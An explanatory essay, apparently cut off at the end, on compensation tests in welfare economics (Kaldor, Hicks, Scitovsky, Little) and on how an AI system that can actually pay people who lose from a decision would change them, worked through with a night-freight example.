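# Actual and hypothetical compensation when an AI system can pay the losers

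## What is a compensation test, and what changes if an AI system can make the payments?

A compensation test is a rule for judging a change that helps some people and harms others, such as a new airport or the end of a tariff. The change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. The rule comes from welfare economics, which studies when one state of affairs is better for a society than another, and it underlies much of the cost-benefit analysis that governments use to choose between projects.

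The economists who proposed the tests in 1939 had policies such as tariffs in mind. A government would have struggled to find everyone who lost from such a policy, work out how much each had lost and send the money. An AI system that makes a decision for a whole population might do this work as part of the decision. *Hypothetical compensation*, which the losers could receive but do not, could then become *actual compensation*, which they do receive and which leaves them no worse off by their own preferences. Whether that makes the tests obsolete depends on what they were for.

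### Why almost no large decision harms nobody

The least controversial kind of improvement is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), the British economist John Hicks explained its appeal by comparing people to thermometers. Each person has their own preferences, so an economist who wants to take society's temperature has an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles. He can ignore them and use his own judgment, which Hicks left to prophets and social reformers. He can average the readings, but then he has to choose weights (even equal weights are a choice), and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set to another. A Pareto improvement avoids this problem because at least one reading rises and none falls.

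Very few decisions of any size meet this standard. Hicks observed that ordinary changes in economic policy move prices, which helps people on one side of the market and hurts those on the other. Cheaper bread, for example, helps the people who buy it but hurts the farmers who grow the wheat. Even if prices don't change, a decision that affects many people is likely to harm someone. If a decision has a 1% chance of harming each person, independently of the rest, the chance that it harms none of 1,000 people is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Real harms tend to cluster, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a decision fails the standard if even one person loses slightly. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, points out that a Pareto improvement would win a unanimous vote. A planner who accepts nothing less therefore gives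 a veto to everyone with anything to lose.

### The Corn Laws and the tests of 1939

Many British economists of the early twentieth century got round this by weighing one person's gain against another's loss. They reasoned that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction as long as production does not fall. Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, attacked that step in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He accepted that observers who disagree about which of two goods A prefers at given prices can test the matter by asking A or watching what A does. But if they disagree about how A's satisfaction from an income of £1,000 compares with B's from £2,000, A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied, and no further observation will settle it. Robbins imagined someone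 from another civilisation who was sure that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Robbins thought one could call this view hateful but could not show that it was false. He granted that people compare satisfactions all the time and that it may be convenient to treat everyone's capacity for satisfaction as equal, but he did not consider this part of science.

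In a 1938 presidential address, the Oxford economist Roy Harrod replied to Robbins with the repeal of the Corn Laws, a case that most economists thought closed. The laws had taxed imported grain, and their repeal in 1846 helped the people who bought bread and harmed the landowners. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod argued that the community's gain exceeds the landlords' loss only if everyone affected counts as equal in some sense. Robbins had just ruled out that assumption, so on his terms an economist could not recommend free trade or anything else that hurt somebody. *The Paretian System*, a history of the debate on HET Website, quotes Harrod's verdict that the economist as adviser would be "completely stultified".

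Robbins's published comment on the address, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), described the practical implications of his differences with Harrod as very slender. In 1981, according to HET Website, he wrote that he would defend the repeal on the grounds of the general usefulness of wider markets and greater liberty of choice, and would not try to add up utilities. This argument is consistent, but it rests on a value judgment, as Harrod's did, and it does not help much with a decision that barely affects markets or liberty.

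Nicholas Kaldor thought economists did not need to compare a landlord's distress with a labourer's relief. Boianovsky (2015), in *Optimum saving and growth*, traces the compensation principle to Harrod's address, and Kaldor's 1939 note took up the same example. Kaldor argued that the economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off than before if the state compensated every landlord in full. His test compares the money needed to compensate the landlords with the money everyone else could spare. For Kaldor, whether the landlords should actually get the money was "a political question on which the economist, qua economist, could hardly pronounce an opinion", in a passage quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law.

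Hicks generalised the idea three months later. His paper first defines a "permitted reorganisation" of the economy strictly, as one that makes nobody worse off. A few pages later, after admitting that no simple reform qualifies, he redefines it as one that would *allow* the losers to be compensated and still show a net advantage. Most of the later dispute is about this change, which replaces the requirement that nobody be harmed with the requirement that any harm could be compensated. Hicks was uneasy about uncompensated losers, but he declined to say that they should always be compensated, because he thought that was a question of distribution with no generally acceptable answer. He also remarked that reformers had usually pushed their measures through without compensation, and that economic progress had accumulated a "roll of victims" as a result.

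Economists call a change a *Kaldor-Hicks improvement* if its gainers could fully compensate its losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. A change passes a related test, also named after Hicks, if the losers could not profitably bribe the gainers to give it up. Neither test is fully consistent, because a change and its reversal can sometimes both pass the same test.

### Putting a sum on a gain or a loss

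Applying a compensation test requires an amount of money for each person. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up to get a change or to stop one. *Willingness to accept* is the least a person would take to put up with a change. The two amounts can differ widely for the same person and the same change. A pensioner with $40 to spare can pay at most $40 to keep the street quiet, but she might want at least $120 to put up with the noise.

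The *compensating variation* is the sum of money that, after a change, would return a person to their earlier level of well-being. For a gainer, it is the most they would be willing to pay for the change, and for a loser, it is the least they would be willing to accept as compensation. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law notes that this measure fits the Kaldor-Hicks test well. If the gainers' sums add up to more than the losers', the gainers could compensate the losers, at least where the change doesn't affect relative prices.

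Hicks had already reasoned this way about the closure of a firm. He wrote that the loss is the compensation customers would need for the missing product, plus the compensation producers would need because they earn less elsewhere. This method avoids measuring anyone's satisfaction, but it counts everyone's dollars equally, even though a dollar may matter far more to someone with little money.

How the money is paid also matters. A *lump-sum transfer* is a payment or tax that does not depend on anything the person can change by acting differently. A fixed sum for everyone who lived on a noisy street on some past date comes close, but a monthly payment to whoever lives there now does not, because people can move in to collect it. Hicks expected almost every real form of compensation to affect production somewhat, and he wanted economists to count that cost before they approved a reform. Theorists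 often assume this difficulty away. According to one standard theorem, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome, however equal, once a planner has redistributed what people start with. The textbook chapter *Optimality and comparability* gives the practical problems of lump-sum transfers as the reason the theorem does not settle economic policy.

### Night freight through a district of 100 households

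Suppose a district of 100 households has no freight traffic at night, and an AI system must decide whether to allow it. Eighty households would gain, for example from cheaper deliveries, and each would pay up to $50 for the change. The other twenty sleep close to the route, and each would need at least $120 to accept the noise. The gains total 80 × $50 = $4,000 and the losses total 20 × $120 = $2,400, leaving a surplus of $1,600.

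If the system only opens the route, twenty households end up $120 worse off, and the decision is only a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. The system could also make *side payments*, transfers that accompany a decision so that someone accepts it or is no worse off for it. Each gaining household pays $35, which raises $2,800, and each losing household receives $130, for a total of $2,600. This leaves $200 for running costs.

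| | Freight without payments | Freight with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 80 gainers | +$50 | +$15 |
| Each of the 20 losers | −$120 | +$10 |
| Left for running costs | none | $200 |
| Total surplus | $1,600 | $1,600 |

The payments change who has the surplus but not its size, which is the same in both columns. Any payment between $120 and $190 per losing household, not just $130, would leave nobody worse off, provided $200 was set aside for running costs and the eighty winning households shared the bill equally.

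Kaldor's test is still useful here, though in a more limited role than he gave it. If the losses had exceeded the gains, no set of payments within the district could have fully compensated everyone who lost. The test therefore identifies decisions whose losers could be fully compensated without outside money. The "political question" of whether to compensate them also becomes harder to set aside. An economist who recommends repeal can leave Parliament to decide whether to compensate the landlords. When one system controls both the permit and the payments, whoever sets its rules has to make that decision too, because paying the losers nothing is one of the options.

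### One system that decides, or many that bargain

In a central design, a single AI system picks both the outcome and the payments. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) covers the choice of outcome. It argues that aligning an algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person is a problem of social choice, which means combining people's conflicting preferences into one decision. The paper derives decision rules that maximise total welfare subject to constraints, including limits on the harm to any individual or group, and illustrates them with human preferences on matters such as kidney allocation and charitable food distribution.

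A limit on harm partly serves the same purpose as compensation, but for a yes-or-no decision it forces a choice. In the freight district, a limit of zero would keep the route closed and forgo the $1,600, while a limit of $120 would open the route and leave twenty households with their full loss. If the system can make payments, it can open the route and still meet the limit of zero.

Some parties can insist on terms like these because they are free to walk away. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two states, companies or individuals that might build one AI system to serve them both. If the shared system is not attractive enough to each of them, they may obtain separate, competing systems instead. Households beside a freight route do not have that option, so a central system will pay them only if its designers or the law require it.

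The other design gives each household its own AI agent, and the agents bargain. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is one source for this design. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, also envisions agents as faithful representatives that negotiate and verify on people's behalf. The hope is that agents will reduce *transaction costs*, the costs of finding the people affected, reaching an agreement with them and enforcing it. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi and colleagues, 2025) predicts that these costs will fall dramatically in digital markets.

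In the freight district, each agent for the twenty households would refuse anything under $120, and each agent for the eighty would offer at most $50. A deal that all 100 agents sign is a Pareto improvement for the households, as long as each agent knows what its household wants. Researchers have begun to build tools for such deals. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops contracts that language-model agents negotiate and execute themselves, and a benchmark that tests whether self-interested agents cooperate.

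Easy negotiation may still not be enough. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers giving every worker a bargaining agent, in a model where part of the harm from each firm's automation falls on other firms. A deal between a firm and its own workers does not cover the harm to other firms. A deal among all the firms would, but each firm has a reason to break it, even when negotiating takes no effort.

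### What has to hold for the payments to work

Under either design, the payments turn a Kaldor-Hicks improvement into an actual Pareto improvement only if certain conditions are met, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

Payments and charges have to fit each household. Suppose that nineteen of the losing households would accept $110 and the last, a family of light sleepers, would need $310. Total losses are still $2,400, but a flat payment of $130 now leaves that family $180 worse off. A charge can also turn a winner into a loser. A household that values the freight at only $30 loses $5 when it pays the $35 charge.

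Someone also has to know these sums, and people have reasons to misstate them. If each of the twenty asked for $250, the claims would total $5,000, which is more than all the gains together. A system that relied on those claims would keep the route closed by mistake.

Even with perfect knowledge, the scheme has to be affordable. A surplus of $1,600 is $16 for each household in the district. If questioning, charging and paying each household costs more than $16, administration uses up the whole surplus from the freight.

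The money then has to reach the twenty households. Freight can start on Monday while a budget, a court case or a change of government delays the payments, and until they arrive the households live with the noise uncompensated.

The loss must also be one that a payment can make good. The $120 figure describes a household that would take $120 and think itself no worse off. If one resident is ill and broken sleep would endanger her life, she may not accept any sum. In that case, her loss has no dollar value to include in the $2,400 or subtract from her neighbours' gains.

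## Why should payments that are never made count in favour of a change?

If the system opens the freight route without paying the twenty households beside it, they lose sleep and get nothing in return. The decision still counts as a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because the system could have compensated them.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000) that compensation tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". If the gainers do pay, the test is redundant because the result is already a Pareto improvement. If they don't, it is unclear in what sense society is better off. Sen imagined an official telling a loser not to worry, because full compensation is possible and the fact that nobody intends to pay it is merely a difference in distribution.

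Calling the test "redundant" is slightly too strong, since a planner who has not yet decided can still use it to check the budget. But this use does not explain why a change is good when the losers get nothing.

### Counting every dollar equally

*An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement* (Cernea and Kanbur, 2002) presents a sociologist's and an economist's views of forced relocation. Ravi Kanbur, the economist, argued that without payment the test is logically equivalent to adding up everyone's gains and losses with equal weights. Equal weighting is a value judgment, which Kaldor had hoped to avoid. Minken (2019) similarly argues that if travellers differ too much, an analyst of transport projects needs strong ethical assumptions to add up their benefits.

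Other weights can reverse the answer. Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, describes a rule that divides each small gain or loss by the income of the person who has it. Suppose the eighty gaining households in the freight district earn $100,000 a year and the twenty losing households earn $40,000. The gains then count for 4,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.04 and the losses for 2,400 ÷ 40,000 = 0.06, so under this rule opening the route without payments does more harm than good, although it produced a surplus of $1,600 with equal weights. If the system makes the payments, it doesn't have to choose between these rules, because every household gains and the total is positive under any positive weights.

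Equal weights also favour people who have money to offer. Lozada (2021) points out that a theft passes the test if the thief is rich enough that he could have paid the owner's price and still gained, but fails if he is too poor to pay it. In *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, Glick and Lozada (2025) make the related objection that the standard case for free trade treats total surplus as if it were social welfare, although trade often does lasting harm to workers.

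### Leaving distribution to politics

One reply, following Kaldor's remark about the landlords, is that the test only shows what is possible, and politicians decide whether to compensate the losers. HET Website calls this perhaps the best of the defences, but accepting it means conceding most of Sen's point. If the gains would cover the losses, that is a good reason to make the change and compensate the losers, but not yet a reason to make it without compensating them.

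The reply also assumes that the size of the gains can be separated from how they are divided. Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis*, traces this separation to unstated assumptions about the good used to measure the gains. Moving a dollar from one person to another cannot change a total measured in dollars, so the transfer looks neutral however it affects the two people.

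In practice, nobody may take up the political half. Kanbur recounts what happened at the World Bank, which put weights for distribution into its operational manual in 1980. According to the economists I. M. D. Little and James Mirrlees, staff hardly ever used them. They were under pressure to get money out, and Little and Mirrlees thought an analyst who honestly reported against several projects would never win promotion. (Little also proposed a test of his own, which judges the distribution a change produces.)

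### Losing now and winning later

Another defence is that a society that always follows the test might eventually leave everyone ahead, since a household that loses from night freight may gain from next year's clinic. Hicks made this argument in 1941. Cernea and Kanbur include two other versions. Harold Hotelling, writing about railways in 1938, trusted the law of averages to even out the benefits to some extent, "but never completely". A. Henderson, writing in 1947 about how to pay for bridges, thought everyone would probably gain as long as the changes were numerous and their effects fell at random. In *Probabilistic Compensation Criteria* (1972), Polinsky used probability to develop the argument and considered many changes together.

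Gains and losses can take a long time to average out. Suppose the district faces a series of decisions like the one on freight, each with twenty losers chosen at random. In each decision, a household has an 80% chance of gaining $50 and a 20% chance of losing $120, for an average gain of $16. The chance that a household is behind overall rises from 20% after one decision to about 32% after ten, when three losses are enough to put it behind. It falls to about 1% after a hundred decisions, provided the household is still there to collect its gains.

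Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, tested the idea with computer simulations. They generated portfolios of up to 100 projects, each with total benefits above its costs, and picked the people who benefited at random. Everyone shared the costs in the same proportions as the US income tax. In most runs, about 90% of people came out ahead after only about twenty projects. The figure rose no higher because the top tenth of earners paid about 70% of the costs but were no more likely than anyone else to benefit. When everyone paid the same amount, the whole population came out ahead in most runs.

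These results depend heavily on the winners being chosen at random for each project. Zerbe and Scott also ran a version in which gaining from one project raised a person's odds of gaining from the next. When each gain or loss changed the odds by less than 10%, 91% of the simulations left at least nine people in ten ahead. For all adjustments below 30%, only 60% of the simulations did so, and with larger adjustments the results varied too widely to support the defence. Zerbe and Scott accept that real costs and benefits are not independent from one project to the next. For example, if the same twenty households live beside every new freight route, a hundred decisions leave each of them $12,000 worse off.

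Some losses are also too large for later gains to offset. Kanbur thought big dams clearly broke the conditions for the long-run argument. Michael Cernea, the sociologist in the exchange, cites an estimate that development projects forced more than 20 million people in India to move between 1950 and 1980, and that 75% of them ended up worse off. Hotelling wanted compensation, or at least relief to cover subsistence, wherever a loss caused serious hardship. According to HET Website, Little made the more general objection that nothing guarantees a later change will ever favour the losers.

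An AI system could rely less on luck by tracking each household's gains and losses and choosing later projects that favour those who are behind. Zerbe and Scott suggest using past results in roughly this way. But this would compensate the losers, though late and in kind, so the defence would no longer rest on payments that are never made.

### A minimum income for everyone

Kanbur looked to the general system of taxes and benefits. As a young economist he had disliked the Pareto standard because a planner following it cannot endorse taking even one dollar from a billionaire to give to a pauper. He later moved partly back towards it because he did not want to offset one poor person's loss against another's gain. In his example, a reform makes one poor person better off by 100 and another worse off by 30. A redesigned version makes both better off by 30, and the redesign costs 10. The original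 closes more of the total poverty gap (70 against 60), but Kanbur prefers the version in which neither person loses. He also expected losers to resist, which could use up part of the gains or stop the reform.

Redesigning every reform like this takes a lot of information and requires compensation in real time, which Kanbur thought might be very difficult. He therefore proposed a social minimum, a standing system that takes resources from people above an agreed level of income and raises everyone below it to that level. With this in place, a planner could judge each reform by its total surplus and rely on the minimum to protect the poor.

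Kanbur recognised that losers above the minimum would still need specific compensation if the planner wanted to reduce their resistance. Income-based benefits can also miss losses among the poor. In the freight district, a household that loses $120 worth of sleep has the same income as before, so the benefit system cannot detect the loss. The minimum protects people from destitution, but it does not compensate the twenty households for what they lose.

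An AI system that could work out compensation for each reform as it went along might manage what Kanbur considered a very difficult task, but it would probably still miss some people. Kanbur saw no way to avoid the remaining choice between going ahead with a project that makes some poor people poorer and stopping it, which leaves others as poor as they were when it would have helped them.

### When two policies each beat the other

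In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test may not give a clear answer, though the defences so far assume that it does. For example, a society of two people, Adam and Eve, might have to choose between policies *x* and *y*. Each policy produces more of one good and less of another, and under either policy the two can transfer goods between them. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each person separately. Adam prefers a 7 to a 6, but his 6 cannot be compared with Eve's.

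| Policy | Without transfers | After transfers |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Adam 6, Eve 2 | Adam 3, Eve 7 |
| *y* | Adam 2, Eve 6 | Adam 7, Eve 3 |

Suppose policy *x* is in force without transfers, so Adam has 6 and Eve has 2. Policy *y* passes Kaldor's test because transfers under *y* could give them 7 and 3, which both prefer. If society adopts *y* without transfers, Adam has 2 and Eve has 6. Now *x* passes the test, because transfers under *x* could give them 3 and 7. An automated planner that ran the test every month and never paid anyone would switch policies every month, and each switch would count as an improvement.

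The cycle stops if the system actually makes the transfers. Starting from *x*, it adopts *y* and makes the transfers in the same step, which takes Adam from 6 to 7 and Eve from 2 to 3. No other outcome in the table is at least as good for both, so the system stays there. Starting from *y*, it adopts *x* with transfers and stops with Adam at 3 and Eve at 7. Both paths are Pareto improvements, but the starting point determines which policy the system adopts and whether Adam or Eve ends up with more.

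Economists first tried to repair the test without requiring payment. Scitovsky proposed that a change should pass only if the reverse change fails. Under this rule, neither policy in the table beats the other. But the economist William Gorman showed in 1955 that, with three policies, the first can beat the second and the second can beat the third without the first beating the third. A series of fully compensated changes cannot lead back to its starting point, because each change leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

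Paul Samuelson had found a different fault in 1950, which The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains. By Scitovsky's rule, *y* with transfers (7 and 3) beats *x* without them (6 and 2), while *y* without transfers does not. Yet Adam and Eve could reach the same set of outcomes under *y* in both cases. Samuelson wanted to compare all the outcomes that transfers could achieve under each policy. *y* passes his test only if its *utility possibility frontier*, the outer limit of the combinations of well-being the two could reach, lies entirely outside *x*'s.

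That standard is much harder to meet. In the table, the frontiers cross because only *x* can give Eve 7 and only *y* can give Adam 7. The test therefore cannot rank the policies, although both people would gladly accept the compensated move from *x* to *y*. Gravel (2001), in *On the difficulty of combining actual and potential criteria*, proved that, in general, a planner who uses a test like Samuelson's alongside the Pareto standard can be sure of avoiding conflicts between them only where the frontiers do not cross.

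The possibility of compensation can also be a poor guide to how people actually fare. Lozada shows that a change which increases the total supply of goods passes a version of Kaldor's test even if the new division leaves everyone worse off than before. It passes because the larger total could have been divided better.

### When the valuations add up but the money runs out

Even an AI system that intends to pay the losers can go wrong if it adds up what the change is worth to each person (the compensating variations) and goes ahead whenever the total is positive. In 1974 the economist Robin Boadway showed that if a change alters relative prices, the total can be positive even though the gainers cannot compensate the losers and stay ahead.

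Suppose Adam and Eve share 20 loaves of bread and 16 bottles of wine. Adam only wants bread. Eve wants both, and her well-being depends on her number of loaves multiplied by her number of bottles. At first Adam has 4 loaves, and Eve has the other 16 loaves and all the wine. A reform then moves 12 loaves from Eve to Adam and produces nothing new. If a bottle always costs $1, a loaf costs $1 before the reform and $4 after it, because Eve, the only one with wine to trade, has only 4 loaves left.

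Adam gains 12 loaves at $4 each, or $48. Eve's remaining 4 loaves and 16 bottles are worth $32. At the new prices, the cheapest bundle that makes her as well off as before is 8 loaves and 32 bottles, since 8 × 32 equals her original 16 × 16. That bundle costs $64, so she needs another $32. Subtracting this from Adam's $48 leaves an apparent surplus of $16.

But the surplus disappears when Adam tries to pay her. If he gives her $32 worth of bread, or 8 loaves, Eve has 12 loaves and 16 bottles, which leaves her worse off than when she had 16 of each. The $32 would have been enough only if she could buy 32 bottles of wine, but only 16 exist. To compensate her fully, Adam has to return all 12 loaves, which undoes the reform.

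The calculation is just as misleading for the reverse change. If the loaves go back to Eve, the price of bread falls to $1. Adam then needs $12 for the 12 loaves he loses. Eve's goods are again worth $32, but she would be as well off as under the reform with 8 loaves and 8 bottles, which cost $16 at these prices, so she could give up the other $16.

| | Making the reform | Undoing the reform |
|---|---|---|
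| Adam | +$48 | −$12 |
| Eve | −$32 | +$16 |
| Total | +$16 | +$4 |

Both totals are positive, although the same bread and wine have only changed hands. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes this as the normal result, citing Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson. They showed that the total is never negative for moves between efficient outcomes, and that it is generally positive if relative prices change and people switch to cheaper goods. Each person's sum assumes that he or she can make that switch at the going prices, but there may not be enough of the cheaper goods for everyone to do so at once.

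The result also undermines a claim by Zerbe and Scott. They recommend dropping potential compensation and comparing each project's net value directly with the status quo, which they say rules out reversals. But if net value is the sum of compensating variations, Adam and Eve's reform has a positive net value when they start without it, and so does undoing it when they start with it.

A system that relies on such totals can therefore promise payments it cannot fund. It might approve a national housing or energy policy because the valuations add up to a surplus, but rents or fuel prices could then change so much that the promised sums no longer cover the losers' losses. Adding up the valuations is safe if relative prices stay the same, if people do not substitute one good for another, or if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending between goods in the same proportions at any income.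 A freight permit in one district probably leaves relative prices almost unchanged, apart from some effect on rents near the route.

A negative total still means that the gainers cannot compensate the losers in full. If the total is positive, the system has to forecast prices with the payments included and then confirm that each loser can buy enough to be as well off as before. Lozada quotes the economists Donald Keenan and Arthur Snow, who called implementing compensation tests with these measures "a formidable task". They also give a simpler check that rules out some bad cases. If the gainers can compensate the losers and stay ahead, society's new total of goods must be worth more than the old total at the *old* prices. Adam and Eve have the same 20 loaves and 16 bottles before and after their reform, so it fails this check.

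## What does Little's criterion add, and is it still needed when losers are paid?

Kaldor and Hicks left the question of who gains and who loses to politicians. The Oxford economist Ian Little thought nobody could call a change good without answering it, so he made the answer part of his own criterion. He worked on the criterion in the late 1940s as Hicks's graduate student. According to Bliss and Joshi (2014), in *Ian Malcolm David Little*, Hicks was so affronted by Little's criticism that he tried to have Little's scholarship stopped. Little's thesis became *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950; second edition 1957, reissued 2002).

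### The two parts of the criterion

Coate (1999) quotes Little's criterion from a 1958 printing in *An Efficiency Approach to the Evaluation of Policy Changes*. Under this criterion, a change is desirable if "it would result in a good redistribution of wealth" and if "the potential losers could not profitably bribe the potential gainers to oppose the change". Bliss and Joshi word the distributional part more weakly, requiring only that the redistribution be "not-unfavourable".

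The bribery part of Little's criterion is Hicks's test, but Little used it for a different reason. If the losers could bribe the gainers to give up the change, moving money from the losers to the gainers would leave both groups better off than the change would. The change would then be a wasteful way to help the gainers, however much they deserved help.

The freight district shows how the two parts fit together. Suppose the AI system kept the street quiet but took $120 from each of the twenty households beside the route and gave $30 to each of the other eighty. Opening the route without payments would be better than this transfer, because the twenty would each lose $120 either way, while the eighty would each gain $50 instead of $30. Opening the route without payments is therefore equivalent to making the transfer and giving each of the eighty an extra $20. The extra $20 harms nobody, but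 whether the transfer is good depends on who the twenty and the eighty are.

### Why Little said the tests were not tests

Anthony de Jasay, writing for Econlib, reports Little's point that Kaldor and Hicks had offered a definition of a good change, not a test of one. Litmus paper is a test for acid because chemists can check its results against other ways of detecting acidity. Economists have no separate measure of society's gain to check a compensation test against. When a change passes, they know only that the gainers could pay the losers. Calling this an increase in wealth or efficiency makes it sound as if they had learned more than that.

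Little also had a practical worry, which *Welfare Economics* connects with a 1946 warning from the economist A. Radomysler that constant use of the tests might reduce the purchasing power of the poor. A community could then record repeated "improvements" while its poorest members became steadily poorer.

Defenders of the tests often compare the economy to a cake, whose size economists can measure before politicians slice it. When Macmillan turned down Little's thesis, its anonymous referee complained that he seemed unable to grasp this distinction between the cake's size and its division. This frustrated Little, who had argued at length that nobody knows the size of the cake until they know how it is sliced.

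The earlier example of Adam and Eve's bread and wine illustrates his point. When Eve has most of the bread, a loaf costs the same as a bottle, so the 20 loaves and 16 bottles are worth 36 bottles of wine. After 12 loaves move to Adam, a loaf costs as much as four bottles, and the same goods are worth 96 bottles. But measured in bread, their value falls from 36 loaves to 24.

### Comparing people as a matter of fact

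Judging a redistribution requires comparing how well off different people are, which Robbins had ruled out of economics. Little replied that such comparisons are normally "empirical judgments about the real world", in a passage that HET Website quotes. He argued partly that words such as "happy" and "better off" have commonly understood criteria, so people cannot apply them as they like. In Bliss and Joshi's example, someone who calls a mass murderer a good man shows only that he does not know how to use the words. Little also relied on what anyone can observe, such as how people react to changes in their income. On this view, the claim that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one is common sense backed by evidence.

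This is a good answer when one household cannot afford heating and another is choosing a second car. It helps less when two households have similar incomes, because observers could watch both for years and still disagree.

Little's criterion is not entirely factual. According to Bliss and Joshi, the central point of his book is that any legitimate criterion of improvement includes an ethical judgment about distribution. HET Website therefore goes too far when it presents Little as treating the choice of the best outcome for society as a factual question. An AI system with good data might establish that the twenty households are worse off than the eighty, but someone would still have to decide how much that should count.

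### Adam and Eve, and night freight again

In the earlier table, a planner who followed Kaldor's test without paying anyone would keep switching between *x* (Adam 6, Eve 2) and *y* (Adam 2, Eve 6). Neither switch passes Little's criterion. If the planner proposes to replace *x* with *y*, Adam can offer Eve a transfer under *x* that leaves him with 3 and her with 7, which both prefer to *y*. If the planner proposes to go back, Eve can offer Adam a transfer under *y* that leaves him with 7 and her with 3, which both prefer to *x*. A planner who wants to help Eve should keep *x* and make the transfers.

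In the freight district, the eighty gaining households would need at least $4,000 in total to give up the freight. The twenty losing households could offer about $2,400 at most, because people rarely pay more to prevent a nuisance than they would accept to put up with it. The losers cannot profitably bribe the gainers, so freight without compensation passes the bribery part of Little's criterion.

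If the eighty earn $100,000 a year and the twenty earn $40,000, the permit takes from poorer households and gives to richer ones, so it fails the distributional part on any ordinary view of fairness. If the incomes are reversed, it passes both parts. The dollar gains and losses are the same in both cases, so a Kaldor-Hicks planner would open the route either way.

Wealth also affects who can afford a bribe. Suppose the twenty are rich and would each pay up to $250 for a quiet street. They could pay $220 each, or $4,400 in total, which is $55 for each of the eighty. Both groups would prefer this to freight. The permit would still help the poorer households, but it now fails the bribery part because the bribe would help them more.

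Now suppose the twenty are poor. Each would need $250 to accept the noise but could pay only $60 to stop it. Together they can raise $1,200, far short of the $4,000 needed to bribe the eighty, but fully compensating the twenty would cost $5,000, more than the eighty would pay. Neither group can buy the other out, so even a system that could make any payment for free would have to decide whose interests should give way. Only the distributional part of the criterion addresses that question.

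The distributional part does not always favour caution. In the preface to the 2002 reissue, Little still held that the basic fallacy of free-trade dogma was its neglect of income distribution, a complaint that Glick and Lozada renewed in 2025. But he also believed that trade helps the poor in most developing countries, because producing exports takes a lot of labour and so raises demand for workers.

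### Reversals, broken chains and Arrow's theorem

Little debated welfare criteria with Dennis Robertson, James Meade and E. J. Mishan in the *Economic Journal* in 1962. Sen (1963) then took up transitivity, which Gorman had shown Scitovsky's rule lacks, in *Distribution, Transitivity and Little's Welfare Criterion*.

Little's criterion can also be intransitive, since it can support a move from *a* to *b* and another from *b* to *c* but not the direct move from *a* to *c*. Little allowed comparisons between people, so we can use the numbers below to measure Adam's and Eve's well-being on a common scale. We also assume that a more equal division is better.

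| Policy | Without transfers | After transfers |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Adam 10, Eve 1 | Adam 6, Eve 6 |
| *b* | Adam 7, Eve 4 | Adam 4, Eve 5 |
| *c* | Adam 5, Eve 5 | not needed |

Moving from *a* to *b* makes the division more equal. Adam could stop the move only by accepting 6, and he would rather have the 7 he gets under *b*. Moving from *b* to *c* makes the division more equal again, and transfers under *b* would leave Adam with only 4, less than the 5 he gets under *c*. Both moves pass, but the direct move from *a* to *c* fails, because transfers under *a* would give each person 6 instead of 5. A planner who took the two approved steps would therefore end up at *c*, where both people are worse off than they could have been with transfers under *a*. This cannot happen if transfers only move dollars between people without changing the total, because the bribery part then ranks policies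 by their total.

The wording of the distributional part also matters. Bliss and Joshi write that the bribery part deals with Scitovsky's reversals, and in the earlier table it does. But suppose transfers are so wasteful that when Adam has 6 and Eve has 2, he can raise her only to 5, which leaves him with 1. Eve faces the same limits when she has 6 and Adam has 2. Neither can bribe the other to give up a switch, because the switch would give the other 6 and the bribe at most 5. If neither distribution is better than the other, a switch in either direction is "not-unfavourable", so both pass and the planner is back to switching for ever. Under the stricter wording, which requires a good redistribution, neither switch passes.

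Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) posed a more general challenge. Arrow proved that no method of turning people's rankings of outcomes into a ranking for society can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. According to Mongin's *A Concept of Progress for Normative Economics* (2006), Little replied in 1952 that Arrow's theorem had "no relevance to the traditional theory of welfare economics". Arrow's conditions involve comparing what society would choose if people had different tastes, whereas Little took tastes as given.

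That reply held only until 1976, when Kemp and Ng, and Parks in another paper, proved versions of the theorem for a single set of tastes. But these versions depend on a strong condition, which Mongin also describes. If two pairs of outcomes occupy the same places in everyone's rankings, society must rank both pairs the same way. Suppose the same eighty households favour two projects and the same twenty oppose them. Society must then judge both projects the same way, even if the twenty would lose an hour's sleep under one and their homes under the other. Little had good reason to reject this condition, because the distributional part of his criterion depends on who loses and how badly.

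John Chipman and James Moore made a simpler objection in 1978, which Coate takes up. Anyone who can judge one redistribution to be good can presumably judge another to be better. A change that passes both parts of Little's criterion is an improvement, but another feasible change may be a larger improvement, so there is no clear reason to stop at the first that passes.

### When the bribe is one of the options

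The bribe in Little's criterion is hypothetical, like Kaldor's compensation. An AI system that can collect and deliver money could actually carry out the bribe. It would then choose between packages, each consisting of a policy and a set of payments.

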